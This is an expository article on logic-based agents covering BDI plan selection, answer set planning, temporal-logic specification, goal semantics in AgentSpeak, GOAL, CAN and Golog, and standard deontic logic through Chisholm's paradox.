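# Logic-based agents with goals, obligations and preferences: what they can express and why they are hard to verify

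## How a logic-based agent works and what it means to check one

A software agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them without a person choosing each action. The designers of a logic-based agent write down, in a formal language, what the agent takes to be true, what it should bring about and which courses of action it can take. Some languages can also express what the agent must or must not do, and which of several acceptable outcomes it should prefer. A general-purpose interpreter or solver then works out the actions from these statements. Researchers have built agents this way since the 1980s and still do. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), for example, puts such an agent in charge of an autonomous system's executive decisions.

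Because the statements are explicit, a person can read them and a mathematical tool can examine them. It can still be hard to tell whether the agent will behave as its designers intended, because short rules can have consequences that nobody noticed while writing them, and the agent acts in a world its designers only partly know.

### Beliefs, plans and a trip home

Much of the research on such agents goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who in 1987 described practical reasoning as two steps: deciding what state of affairs to bring about, then deciding how. Programmers turned this into the BDI agent, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. *BDI Agent Architectures* (de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan) defines beliefs as the agent's information about its environment, other agents and itself. Desires, which programmers mostly call goals, are states of affairs to achieve, and intentions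 are commitments to achieving particular goals. In the program, these terms are labels for data. A belief is an entry in a store, such as "raining", and an intention is a plan that the interpreter has started but not finished. The agent program consists of the beliefs, goals, plans and rules that the interpreter runs.

A plan has three parts: the event it responds to, a test on the agent's beliefs (the context condition), and a list of steps. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) uses an agent with three plans for the event "achieve goal go-home".

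| Plan | Context condition | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | A train is imminent | Walk to the train station; check that the train is on time; catch the train; walk home |
| B | It is not raining and the agent has a bicycle | Cycle home |
| C | None (always usable) | Walk to the bus stop; check that buses are running; catch the bus; walk home |

Suppose the agent acquires the goal of going home while it is raining and a train is due. In this kind of system a new goal counts as an event, so the interpreter first collects every plan whose event pattern matches, which here is all three. It then tests their context conditions against the current beliefs. Plan B fails its test because of the rain, which leaves A and C. The interpreter selects one of them, say A, and runs its steps in order.

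The agent walks to the station, and the check shows that the train is late. That step fails, so Plan A fails, and the agent never gets to the steps about catching the train and walking home. The interpreter now tests the context conditions again, leaving out the plan it has already tried. It is still raining, so only Plan C passes, and the agent walks to the bus stop. The drivers are on strike, so Plan C also fails at its second step. If the rain has stopped by now, Plan B is usable and the agent cycles home. Otherwise, no plan is left and the goal fails, along with any larger plan that has "go home" as a step.

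Retrying this way is common but not universal. Some platforms keep the original list of usable plans without testing the conditions again, and some languages let the programmer write a special response to failure. Platforms also differ in how they choose among usable plans. On a dry day, with a train due and a bicycle available, all three plans are usable, and the plans themselves do not determine which one the agent will follow.

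Each plan carries its own conditions, so a programmer can add a taxi plan without changing the other three. But the interpreter applies each condition exactly as written and, in the cycle that Winikoff and Cranefield describe, only when it is choosing a plan. Rain that starts halfway through the ride does not stop Plan B. When a plan fails, its effects remain, so by the time the agent considers Plan B in the story above, it has walked to a station and then to a bus stop. If the programmer used "have bicycle" to mean owning a bicycle rather than standing next to one, the agent may now choose to ride a bicycle that it left at the office.

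A step in a plan can itself be a goal. For example, "catch train" might be an event with two plans, one for buying a ticket at a machine and one for buying it by phone. A goal-plan tree links each goal to the plans that can achieve it, and each plan to its subgoals. The number of routes through the tree, including those with failures, can become very large. An interpreter may also have several intentions under way at once. De Silva and colleagues describe each intention as a stack of plans, with the plan for the current subgoal on top. On every pass, the interpreter takes in new events, updates the beliefs, selects plans for the events and executes one step of one intention.

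### Searching for a plan

A BDI agent uses recipes that somebody wrote in advance, while a planning agent uses a solver to find its actions. The planning agent's designers describe the world and the goal, and the solver searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. The search happens before the agent acts, so a dead end uses only computing time. A BDI agent discovers such problems by acting, for example by walking to the station and finding that the train is late.

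The description of the world is an action theory, which specifies when each action is possible, what it changes and what is true at the start. Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Answer Set Planning* with a suitcase that has two latches, each with its own key. Opening a latch puts it up, and closing it puts it down. After getting a key, the agent holds it. The agent can open a latch only while holding the right key. Two further laws mention no action: the suitcase is locked whenever either latch is down, and unlocked when both are up. At the start, latch 1 is up, latch 2 is down, and the agent holds only key 2.

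If the goal is an unlocked suitcase, the agent only needs to open latch 2. The suitcase then unlocks by the law about the two latches, and the theory contains no separate law that opening latch 2 unlocks it. If both latches had been down, the agent would have needed to get key 1, open latch 1 and open latch 2. Exactly three orders work, because the agent must get the key before opening latch 1 but can open latch 2 at any point.

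Son and colleagues follow the convention that an action with no stated condition is always possible. If a designer forgets the line about keys, the theory describes a suitcase that opens without them. The designer gets no error message, and for two closed latches the solver returns a two-step plan that fails on the real suitcase.

### Rules with more than one answer

To find plans, Son and colleagues translate the action theory into answer set programming (ASP), a rule language in which a solver computes the sets of conclusions that a program supports, called answer sets. In ASP, "not" means that support is missing, which is weaker than a proof of the opposite. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2009), in *Answer Set Programming*, give a program whose only rule is that chess is boring if it is not interesting. Nothing in the program makes chess interesting, so the solver concludes that chess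 is boring. Adding the fact that chess is interesting removes this conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion.

Another of their programs has one fact, that Dilbert is a man, and two rules. The first rule makes a man single if he is not a husband, and the second makes him a husband if he is not single. "Not" again means that support is missing.

A set of conclusions is an answer set if the rules produce exactly that set when every "not" is checked against it. For example, the set in which Dilbert is a man and single is an answer set, because he is not a husband in it, so the first rule produces "single" and the second produces nothing. By the same reasoning, the set in which he is a man and a husband is also an answer set. A set in which he is both single and a husband is not an answer set, because each conclusion blocks the rule that would produce the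 other. A set in which he is neither is also ruled out, because both rules would then apply.

The program therefore has two answer sets. Other programs have one or none, and this one would have none if we added rules that forbid each of "single" and "husband". When a program has several answer sets, what follows from its rules depends on the kind of reasoning used. Cautious reasoning accepts only what is true in every answer set, so the only conclusion here is that Dilbert is a man. Brave reasoning accepts whatever is true in at least one, so "single" and "husband" also follow.

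For planning, designers want several answer sets. One rule requires exactly one action at each time step but leaves open which. Two constraints eliminate any set in which an action happens when it is not possible or the goal is false at the last step. A pair of rules using "not" preserves whatever the actions don't change. For example, a latch that is up now is up at the next step unless the program derives that it is down. Each remaining answer set is a plan. With a horizon of three steps, the suitcase with both latches down has three plans, one for each order of actions that works.

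Son and colleagues state a theorem that the answer sets correspond exactly to the theory's successful action sequences if the theory is consistent. When an action can have more than one outcome, an answer set shows only that the plan can succeed, and the survey calls such a plan an "optimistic plan". The theorem relates the ASP program to the action theory but does not establish whether the theory describes the suitcase correctly.

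### Writing down how an agent should behave over time

To check either kind of agent, someone has to write down how it should behave, usually in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for computer science in 1977. LTL treats a run of a system as an endless sequence of separate instants and adds a few operators to ordinary logic.

"Always" requires a condition to hold at every instant. For the agent on its way home, a designer might write "always, if the agent is cycling, it is not raining". "Eventually" requires a condition to hold at some instant, as in "eventually the agent is at home". The operator "until" is stricter than the English word. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) explains that "x until y" means that y eventually holds and that x holds up to that point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* article gives the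 example "I will keep trying until I succeed". Someone who tries forever without succeeding violates the formula, although in ordinary English they have hardly broken their promise. A fourth operator, "next", refers to the following instant.

The operators combine. The encyclopedia article has an example about a mail system: whenever somebody sends a message, an acknowledgement eventually comes back, and the system does not mark the message "sent" before then. In LTL this becomes

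G(Sent → (¬MarkedSent U AckReturned)),

where G stands for "always", U for "until", the arrow for "if … then" and ¬ for "not". The formula has no separate operator for "eventually", because "until" already requires the acknowledgement to arrive.

Both properties of the trip home are false of the three plans. The one about rain fails because Plan B tests for rain only before the ride. The one about getting home fails because the agent never arrives if the train is late, the buses are on strike and it rains steadily. This second property becomes true once the designer adds assumptions, for instance that every step of Plan C succeeds when the agent tries it and that no action goes on for ever. Almost every guarantee about an agent depends on assumptions in this way.

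Model checking examines a system automatically by exploring every state it can reach. For BDI agents, the properties checked are often about beliefs. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* gives the example that the agent will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". A tool can establish this from the agent's code, but whether the agent is actually there also depends on its sensors.

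### The right program and the right rule

An agent's success at its goals is a poor test of its behaviour, so judging the behaviour requires a standard outside those goals. Winikoff and Cranefield imagine a traffic controller that achieves a goal by setting every light at an intersection to green, which is the wrong behaviour. They also imagine a controller with the goal of routing cars across a bridge that an accident has blocked. In that case, it is correct for the controller to fail.

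Software engineers distinguish verification, which means checking whether the program satisfies a stated property, from validation, which means checking whether the stated rules and properties express what the designers want. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) phrases these as "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?"

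*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that shows how the answers can differ. The house could switch on the lights and attempt an evacuation. Its designers gave it the principle of double effect, an ethical rule from Catholic theology that, among other things, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. They gave "people are safe" a value of 10 and "lights on" a value of −1, because the lights use electricity. Then they considered a fire at night, when people need the lights on to see their way out. Because "lights on" had a negative value, it counted as a bad consequence. It was also the means to everybody's safety, so the rule forbade the evacuation.

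The reasoner had applied the rule correctly. Even with a sound proof that the house never breaks the principle as its designers wrote it, people would have stayed in a burning building. In Dennis and Fisher's published simplified model, switching on the lights also breaks another clause, which requires every intended consequence to have a value of at least zero. The system's builders could not agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further effect of the lights being on, which would remove it from the causal chain that leads to safety.

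The program, the written property and the intention can fail to match. Without Plan C, the program no longer satisfies "eventually at home" even when the buses run perfectly, and a model checker can find that error. But the property sets no deadline, so an agent that gets home at four in the morning satisfies it, and examining the program won't reveal that this isn't what was intended. A property can also be too strict. If it requires the traffic controller always to get its cars across the bridge, the controller that rightly gives up fails the check.

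*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a scheme from the software engineers Zave and Jackson, in which P is the program, S the written specification, W the assumptions about the environment and R what the stakeholders require. Development has succeeded if P satisfies S, and if S and W together guarantee R. The first condition can be proved, at least in principle, but the second can't be proved in the same way, because R usually exists only in people's heads. Russell and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify a specification in the same sense as a program, because words like "desirable" have no separate formal definition to prove anything against. W can also be false, and then even a correct proof about a well-chosen property guarantees nothing about what the agent will do.

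That leaves validation to human judgement. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating verified properties into natural language, so that people without formal training can compare them with the requirements. The smart home example suggests that reading alone may not be enough. Each line of its model looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think that many people would have approved it without seeing what the lines implied together. They therefore check particular scenarios as well as the general rule, such as that the house always chooses to evacuate in a fire, by day or by night. Somebody still has to think of this property and write it down, but a resident can quickly tell whether it is the right one.

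## What agent languages can say about goals and plans

The agent on its way home counts its goal as achieved once every step of a plan has succeeded. None of its three plans checks whether the agent is actually at home. Some agent languages include this check, while others leave it to the programmer, because they define goals differently.

### Goals that only start plans

Anand Rao introduced the language AgentSpeak(L) in 1996, and programmers use extended versions of it through interpreters such as Jason and ASTRA. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, write a plan as

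e : b₁ & … & bₘ ← h₁ ; … ; hₙ

where e is the triggering event, the b's form the context condition and the h's are the steps. An event is the addition (+) or deletion (−) of a belief or a goal. For example, +raining occurs when the agent comes to believe that it is raining, and +!home occurs when it acquires the goal !home. A step can be an action, an achievement goal such as !home, or a test goal such as ?home, which succeeds if the agent believes "home".

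The interpreter uses the goal !home only as a signal, although it looks like a condition to bring about. When the interpreter reaches !home in a plan, it generates the event +!home and selects a plan for that event in the usual way. When the selected plan runs out of steps, the interpreter returns to the plan that contained !home without checking whether the agent believes "home". If the programmer renamed !home throughout the program, the agent would behave in the same way.

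Hübner and colleagues describe a robot whose goal is to be at a certain location. Its plan requires more than 20% battery charge and has one step, the action "go". The plan succeeds if the action reports success, even if the robot is somewhere else. They therefore add a test goal as the last step, so that the plan fails unless the robot believes it is at the location. A fuller version of this pattern adds two plans. One ends at once if the robot is already there, and the other drops the goal if the robot comes to believe partway through the original plan that it has arrived. They prefer using this pattern to changing the language, because programmers sometimes need a goal that only runs a procedure.

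Rao's syntax also allowed plans triggered by the deletion of a goal, written −!g, but Rao did not discuss what such a deletion meant. Jason uses it to handle failure. When a plan for g fails, the interpreter generates −!g, and the programmer can write a plan that cleans up or tries again. Without such a plan, Jason tries no alternative, so if we copied the three plans for getting home into Jason, the agent would give up as soon as the train was late. The programmer could add the one-line plan "−!home : true ← !home", which makes the agent try again. But this plan keeps no record of failed plans, so the agent may choose the train again and again as long as it believes one is imminent.

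### Goals as conditions

de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, distinguish "goals-to-do", which are procedures, from "goals-to-be", which describe a state to reach. Their language GOAL is built on the second idea. A GOAL agent has a belief base Σ and a goal base Γ, both containing sentences of ordinary propositional logic. The beliefs must be consistent. A sentence can be in the goal base only if the beliefs do not already entail it and it does not contradict itself.

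The program is a set of rules of the form φ → do(a), where φ can test beliefs (B) and goals (G) together. One rule of their book-buying agent is

B(in_cart(book)) ∧ G(bought(book)) → do(pay_cart).

The agent may pay if it believes the book is in the cart and still has the goal of having bought it. After each action, the interpreter updates the beliefs to Σ′ and removes every goal that they now entail:

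Γ′ = Γ \ {ψ ∈ Γ : Σ′ ⊨ ψ}.

By default, the agent keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved it, which de Boer and colleagues call blind commitment. The programmer can override this default with an explicit "drop" action. Without one, the goal of buying a book that has gone out of print stays in the goal base permanently. Because the agent relies only on its beliefs, it also removes the goal if it mistakenly believes that the payment went through.

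An agent in GOAL can achieve separate goals at different times, so having two goals does not imply having the goal of achieving both at once. For example, an agent can have the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the movies, and achieve one after the other. This can surprise a designer who gives a robot the two goals "door closed" and "robot outside". The robot may close the door, drop that goal, then open the door again to leave and finish with the door open, having achieved each goal at some moment. To require both at once, the designer has to write a single goal, "door closed and robot outside".

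The published definitions of the goal base and its update are not quite consistent. The first requires the goal base to contain the unachieved consequences of each goal, so if a joint goal implies "door closed", the goal base should also contain "door closed" while the door is open. But the update formula only removes goals. If the door closes and then opens again, the formula does not restore "door closed", although the joint goal still implies it. A rule that tests for the goal "door closed" would therefore work under the first definition but not under the update formula.

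### Success, failure and the procedure in between

The language CAN (2002) combines the declarative and procedural views of a goal. In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues define the construct Goal(s, P, f), which means "achieve s using the plans P, and fail if f becomes true". Both s and f are conditions on the agent's beliefs, and they must not be true together.

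If s or f is true at the start, the agent does nothing. Otherwise it runs a plan from P whose condition holds, and the interpreter aborts the plan if s or f becomes true before it finishes. If the plan finishes with both still false, the agent tries again from its current state. It stops pursuing the goal only when s or f becomes true.

Winikoff and colleagues illustrate this with a hungry cat that plans to reach food on a table by first jumping onto a chair. Somebody moves the chair, so the cat switches to a route along a shelf. It finds other food on the shelf, so it abandons the rest of the route and eats. In a second version, somebody moves the food instead. The cat completes its plan by reaching the table but finds no food there, so it keeps pursuing its goal. An AgentSpeak cat whose plan lacked a final test would have counted this as success.

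The failure condition f takes care to write. For the cat, f is "there is no food anywhere". If the cat believes there is food behind a door that it cannot open, neither condition becomes true, so the definition allows the search to continue forever. A designer could give the trip home a deadline by making f "it is past midnight", but the interpreter would then abort the plan at midnight even if the agent were almost home.

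CAN also splits the context condition in two. The interpreter tests one part when it matches the event to plans and the other when it considers running the plan, so a designer can require "not raining" to still be true at that later point. *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) presents a successor language that adds planning goals, for which the agent looks ahead before it acts.

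### Keeping a condition true

An agent can have achievement goals, such as getting home, which end once achieved, and maintenance goals, such as keeping a battery charged, which have no such end. De Silva and colleagues describe triggering the plan for a maintenance goal either after the maintained condition has become false or when a warning condition becomes true, such as the charge falling below 20%.

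In linear temporal logic (LTL), a robot's achievement goal corresponds to a formula such as "eventually at home", and a maintenance goal to one such as "always charged". The match is looser for maintenance goals, because a plan that starts only after the condition has failed may restore it but cannot make the "always" formula true. If the robot responds to a low-battery warning at 20%, the formula is true only if the remaining charge is enough to reach a charger.

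De Boer and colleagues define the GOAL language for achievement goals. A programmer can imitate a maintenance goal with a rule that adopts the goal "charged" whenever the battery is low, and the interpreter drops that goal after each recharge. In AgentSpeak, a plan triggered by losing the belief "charged" has a similar effect. Both programs include a way to restore the charge but no statement that the battery should stay charged, so a reader has to infer that purpose.

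Hübner and colleagues offer patterns for goals such as "maintain P until Q becomes true". So many variants appeared that *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) proposed a framework to unify them. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) later defined how an agent manages both achievement and maintenance goals. However, a 2020 survey by de Silva and colleagues found that most agent languages still did not support arbitrary temporal formulas as goals.

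### Programs with gaps for a solver to fill

Golog belongs to a different tradition. A Golog program is a sketch of a course of action, and a solver fills in the open choices using an action theory. The theory is written in the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation is a history of actions. S₀ is the initial situation, do(a, s) is the situation after action a in s, and Poss(a, s) means that a is possible in s. Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2003), in *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, list the ways to build a program:

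- a: perform the action a, if it is possible.
- φ?: continue only if φ is true now (test).
- δ₁ ; δ₂: run δ₁, then δ₂ (sequence).
- δ₁ | δ₂: run either one (choice).
- πx. δ(x): pick some x and run δ for it (choice of argument).
- δ*: run δ any number of times, including none (iteration).

There are also named procedures. These operators can define "if" and "while". For example, "if φ then δ₁ else δ₂" is (φ? ; δ₁) | (¬φ? ; δ₂).

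The formula Do(δ, s, s′) means that program δ can start in situation s and end in situation s′. For a sequence, Do(δ₁ ; δ₂, s, s′) is true if δ₁ can lead from s to some situation s″ and δ₂ can lead from s″ to s′. To run a program, the solver searches for a list of actions that provably takes the program from S₀ to an end, so each choice takes the rest of the program into account. Given (a | b) ; φ?, it picks b if only b makes φ true. Such programs are expressive enough that no algorithm can decide every question about what they do.

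*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) describes a delivery agent whose program for one route amounts to "take some road to stop L1, then some road from there to the destination". The precondition for taking a road rules out closed roads, as well as roads to stop L3 if the weather is bad or the shipment is express. An express van could physically drive to L3, but this would probably breach the quality-of-service requirements. The theory therefore treats both what the agent cannot do and what its owners do not want as impossible, and its notation does not distinguish between them.

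Do relates only the beginning and the end of a run. ConGolog, an extension of Golog, also handles programs that run side by side and events outside the agent's control, so its definition has to proceed step by step. Trans(δ, s, δ′, s′) is true if one step of δ in s can lead to s′ with the program δ′ still to run. Final(δ, s) is true if δ may stop in s. A step of δ₁ ; δ₂ is a step of δ₁ or, if δ₁ may already stop, a step of δ₂. Banihashemi and colleagues then define a complete run as any number of steps followed by a legal stop:

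Do(δ, s, s′) ≡ ∃δ′ (Trans*(δ, s, δ′, s′) ∧ Final(δ′, s′)).

Two programs can have the same Do relation but differ in their individual steps. Both (a ; b) | (a ; c) and a ; (b | c) allow a followed by b, or a followed by c. But after performing a, an agent running (a ; b) | (a ; c) has committed to either b or c. If b then becomes impossible, the agent may be stuck, whereas an agent running a ; (b | c) can still do c.

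ConGolog's plain concurrency, δ₁ ∥ δ₂, interleaves the steps of two programs in any order. In prioritised concurrency, δ₁ ⟩⟩ δ₂, the program δ₂ may take a step only when δ₁ cannot. A designer can put "if the battery is low, recharge" on the left and the day's deliveries on the right. ConGolog also has interrupts, which start a program whenever a condition becomes true.

When processes run concurrently, the same program can behave differently depending on whether the language treats a test as a separate step. The running example in Mascardi and colleagues is a seller with 1000 oranges. Suppose that two concurrent processes each test whether 600 oranges are in stock and then ship 600. In the original definition of ConGolog, a test is a separate step, so both tests can succeed before either process ships anything. The seller then ships 1200 oranges, unless the action theory rules out shipping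 oranges that are not in stock. In the version that Banihashemi and colleagues use, a test is not a separate step, and each process tests the stock in the same situation in which it ships, so the second shipment cannot go ahead.

### One task in two languages

A small task shows how the two traditions divide the work. A robot finds waste where it is standing and has to put it in a bin. The AgentSpeak version simplifies a program from Bordini, Costantini and colleagues, in *From pure Prolog to logic Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*:

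```
+waste(P)  : robot(P) & bin(Q)       <- pick; !robot(Q); drop.
+!robot(Q) : robot(Q)                <- true.
+!robot(Q) : robot(P) & not P = Q    <- move(P,Q).
```

In Golog, the same task could be:

```
proc clear
   π p, q. (waste(p) ∧ robot(p) ∧ bin(q))? ; pick ;
           ( (p = q)?  |  (p ≠ q)? ; move(p,q) ) ; drop
end
```

The AgentSpeak program specifies when to begin: the moment the robot comes to believe that there is waste. It contains nothing about what "pick", "move" and "drop" do or when they are possible. The Golog program has no trigger, so something else must call "clear". It also needs an action theory, with a precondition for each action and an axiom for each fact that can change. For the waste being in the bin, the axiom might be

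inBin(do(a, s)) ≡ (a = drop ∧ holding(s) ∧ ∃q (robot(q, s) ∧ bin(q, s))) ∨ inBin(s).

After an action, the waste is in the bin if the robot has just dropped it there or if it was already there. The last part of the axiom also implies that nobody ever takes the waste out again, which the designer may not have thought about.

Neither program contains the desired result, that the waste is in the bin, but we can add it to both as a final test. The Golog solver evaluates the test before the robot moves, using the effects that the theory predicts. If the theory implies that the bin is full and the waste will miss it, the solver finds no solution and the robot does not start. If the real bin is full but the theory does not model full bins, the test succeeds and the waste lands on the floor. The AgentSpeak robot runs the test after it has acted, when the waste may already be on the floor, but its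 test uses what the robot then perceives.

The trigger also works as intended only if the robot cannot detect waste from a distance. If the robot can see waste across the room, +waste(P) occurs while the robot is elsewhere, and the first plan is not usable. If the interpreter discards the event, the robot will not clear the waste even when it later passes the spot, because the belief is no longer new. A later call to "clear" in Golog would work, since the program tests where things are when it runs.

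### What the interpreter decides

AgentSpeak leaves three choices to selection functions outside the plans: which event to handle next, which usable plan to adopt for it, and which intention to advance by one step. By default, Jason picks the oldest event and the first usable plan in the program text, and advances the intentions in turn. A programmer can replace these functions, for instance with ones that follow stated preferences.

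Suppose a robot has two intentions, to bring tea and to recharge. Its plan for bringing tea is to go to the kitchen, pick up the tea, go to the office and put the tea down. Its plan for recharging is to go to the charger and charge. If the interpreter finishes one intention before starting the other, both succeed. If it alternates between them, the robot goes to the kitchen, then to the charger, and then fails to pick up the tea because it is no longer in the kitchen. Each plan is correct when it runs alone, and the program text is identical in both cases.

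GOAL programs leave similar freedom. De Boer and colleagues' shopping agent has to buy two books, and the program does not determine whether it pays for each one separately or puts both in the cart first. The language definition allows only "fair" runs, in which the interpreter tries every rule infinitely often. This excludes a run in which the agent fills its cart and never pays. However, fairness does not limit how long an action can be delayed. It also does not guarantee that an action that is only sometimes possible will ever be performed, because the interpreter may try it only when it is impossible.

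The interpreter can affect when a goal ends. In CAN, the check on s and f takes precedence over every other rule, so the agent stops as soon as it believes it has succeeded. In the AgentSpeak pattern from Hübner and colleagues, an ordinary plan drops the goal. The event that triggers this plan has to wait for selection like any other, so the agent may take a few unnecessary steps first. When a goal fails and has no usable recovery plan, a setting in Jason determines whether the interpreter posts the goal again or drops the whole intention.

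The formal definition of such a language therefore describes a set of permitted behaviours, and a particular interpreter produces some of them. If a designer proves a property for all permitted choices, it will still hold if the selection function changes, whereas a successful test on one interpreter does not guarantee this.

### Logics of intention and running programs

Philosophers and computer scientists developed logics that define what it means to believe, want and intend something. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published one of the first in 1990. In their account, an agent that intends something keeps it as a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is impossible.

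*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes a family of such logics. They represent each possible world as a tree of possible futures. The agent believes what is true in all the worlds it considers possible, and two other sets of worlds represent its desires and intentions in the same way. The logics differ in how they relate these sets. Under "strong realism", for example, an agent desires to achieve something only if it believes this is an option. Cohen and Levesque's "realism" has the stranger consequence that an agent desires whatever it believes.

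The logics can also express different kinds of commitment. A blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops commitments accordingly, and an open-minded agent also drops commitments when its desires change. Rao and Georgeff's air-traffic system OASIS had a single-minded scheduler. It kept a landing sequence until all the aircraft had landed or the next one could no longer make its assigned time, so a change in the wind alone did not make it recalculate.

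Rao and Georgeff also wrote an abstract interpreter that follows the theory, but explained why nobody could run it. It would have to work out every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, which no program can do in general. Their practical system therefore uses ready-made plans and stores only simple facts about the present, without "or" or "if … then". A proof about agents in the logic need not apply to this system. For instance, the logic requires an agent's desires to be consistent, but an AgentSpeak interpreter will accept the goals !door_open and !door_closed together without checking whether they conflict.

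De Boer and colleagues blamed the gap between agent logics and programming languages on the lack of a concept of declarative goals. The logics treated goals as conditions, while the languages treated them as procedures, so a theorem about goals did not correspond to anything in a program. The GOAL language has its own logic, whose formulas describe the actual runs of GOAL programs. This connects proofs to programs, but partly by using a more modest logic. It covers only propositional beliefs and achievement goals, and it lets an agent have contradictory goals, which Rao and Georgeff's logics forbid.

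Other researchers made the definitions of existing languages more complete. *Engineering AgentSpeak(L)* gives a formal model of Rao's language that is detailed enough to compute with, and identifies some omissions in the original. Bordini and Hübner later gave a formal semantics for Jason's treatment of failed plans, which had first been described informally. Such work clarifies what a program does, but it does not make the program's goals behave like those in the logics.

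Khan and Lespérance argue in *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language (Extended Version)* that declarative goals were not enough. For efficiency, languages with such goals still ignored the agent's other intentions when choosing a plan, as when the robot left the kitchen before picking up the tea. Their framework requires the agent's chosen goals and plans to be consistent with one another. This is closer to the logics' definition of a rational agent, but it brings back some of the reasoning that Rao and Georgeff had removed to make their system fast.

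### Reactions that belong to a goal

Even in a language with declarative goals, some of an agent's behaviour may not be linked to a goal. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026), a full account of work first presented in 2020, discusses plans triggered by beliefs. For example, a robot may drive to its charger when it believes its battery is low. The designer knows why the robot does this, but the robot's intention to drive there isn't linked to any of its goals.

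In this model, every plan belongs to a goal and can have a goal condition, which ends the plan once the agent believes it to be true. Reactive rules are written inside plans and work only while the agent is pursuing the plan's goal. At the start of each cycle, the interpreter searches every stack of plans from the bottom up, removes achieved goals, and then handles an event. If the event is a change in belief, the interpreter looks for a matching rule in each intention separately and puts the rule's steps ahead of the remaining ones.

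Bordini and colleagues tested this on an agent that announces a task, collects bids for up to four seconds and awards a contract. In ordinary Jason, the plans that react to bids are separate from the goal of awarding the contract. Two of these plans can trigger the award, so the programmer must add a check that no other award for the same task is in progress. In the extended version, the award is the step after collecting bids, so the check is unnecessary.

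With one such agent and eleven bidders, the running time grew in proportion to the number of auctions, and the extended interpreter was faster than ordinary Jason. An extension of ASTRA was also faster than the original. Bordini and colleagues caution that the gain in Jason may be specific to this application. The experiments measured speed, so they do not show whether programmers make fewer mistakes this way.

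Putting rules inside goals makes it easier to see why an agent reacts, but it also changes when the agent reacts. If the low-battery rule is inside the goal of cleaning the floor, a robot with nothing to clean will let its battery run down. If the robot is pursuing two goals that both contain the rule, one low-battery event can trigger the rule twice, leaving the robot with two trips to the charger to make.

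## What they can say about obligations and permissions, and where the formal rules go wrong

In the previous section, the delivery agent's theory treated taking the road to stop L3 as impossible for express shipments, although only the owners' requirements ruled it out. If designers write rules as impossibilities, the agent cannot represent breaking one, so it cannot work out what it should do afterwards. Obligations and permissions need a notation in which a rule can still apply to an agent that breaks it.

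### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It became an active field after the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published a system in 1951. The benchmark today is standard deontic logic (SDL), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* article describes in detail. SDL adds one operator, O, to ordinary logic, and Op means "it is obligatory that p". Pp ("it is permitted that p") is an abbreviation for ¬O¬p, and Fp ("it is forbidden that p") is an abbreviation for O¬p.

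Two axioms matter most here:

- Distribution: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p is true only together with q, and p ought to be true, then q ought to be true.
- No conflicts: Op → ¬O¬p. If p is obligatory, its opposite is not.

Logicians explain these formulas with possible worlds. A world is acceptable if everything obligatory in the actual world is true there. Op is true if p holds in every acceptable world, and Pp is true if p holds in at least one. In SDL, there is always an acceptable world, and the no-conflicts axiom follows because p and ¬p cannot both hold in it. The actual world need not be acceptable, so Op and ¬p can both be true, as they are when someone breaks an obligation.

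Someone who promises one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to seems to have two conflicting obligations. Under SDL's no-conflicts axiom, these obligations contradict each other. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a designer who enters both obligations gets a theory that proves anything. The encyclopedia article also describes a person who has to choose between keeping a lunch appointment and helping a choking child. Everyone agrees that the child comes first, but SDL cannot represent one obligation overriding another because it does not allow obligations to conflict.

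### Chisholm's paradox

Unlike conflicting promises, the situation that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described in 1963 seems to involve no real conflict, but SDL still makes it contradictory. Let g stand for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming".

| | In English | In SDL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jones ought to go. | Og |
| 2 | It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them. | O(g → t) |
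| 3 | If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. | ¬g → O¬t |
| 4 | He doesn't go. | ¬g |

Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only once another obligation has been broken. Rules for agents are full of them, for example "if you damage the goods, report it". In English the four sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. In SDL, however, we can continue:

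5. Og → Ot, from line 2 by distribution.
6. Ot, from lines 1 and 5.
7. O¬t, from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O¬t, from line 6 by the no-conflicts axiom.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. Line 6 describes what Jones should do if he behaves well, and line 7 describes what he should do given that he is staying at home, but SDL uses the same O for both.

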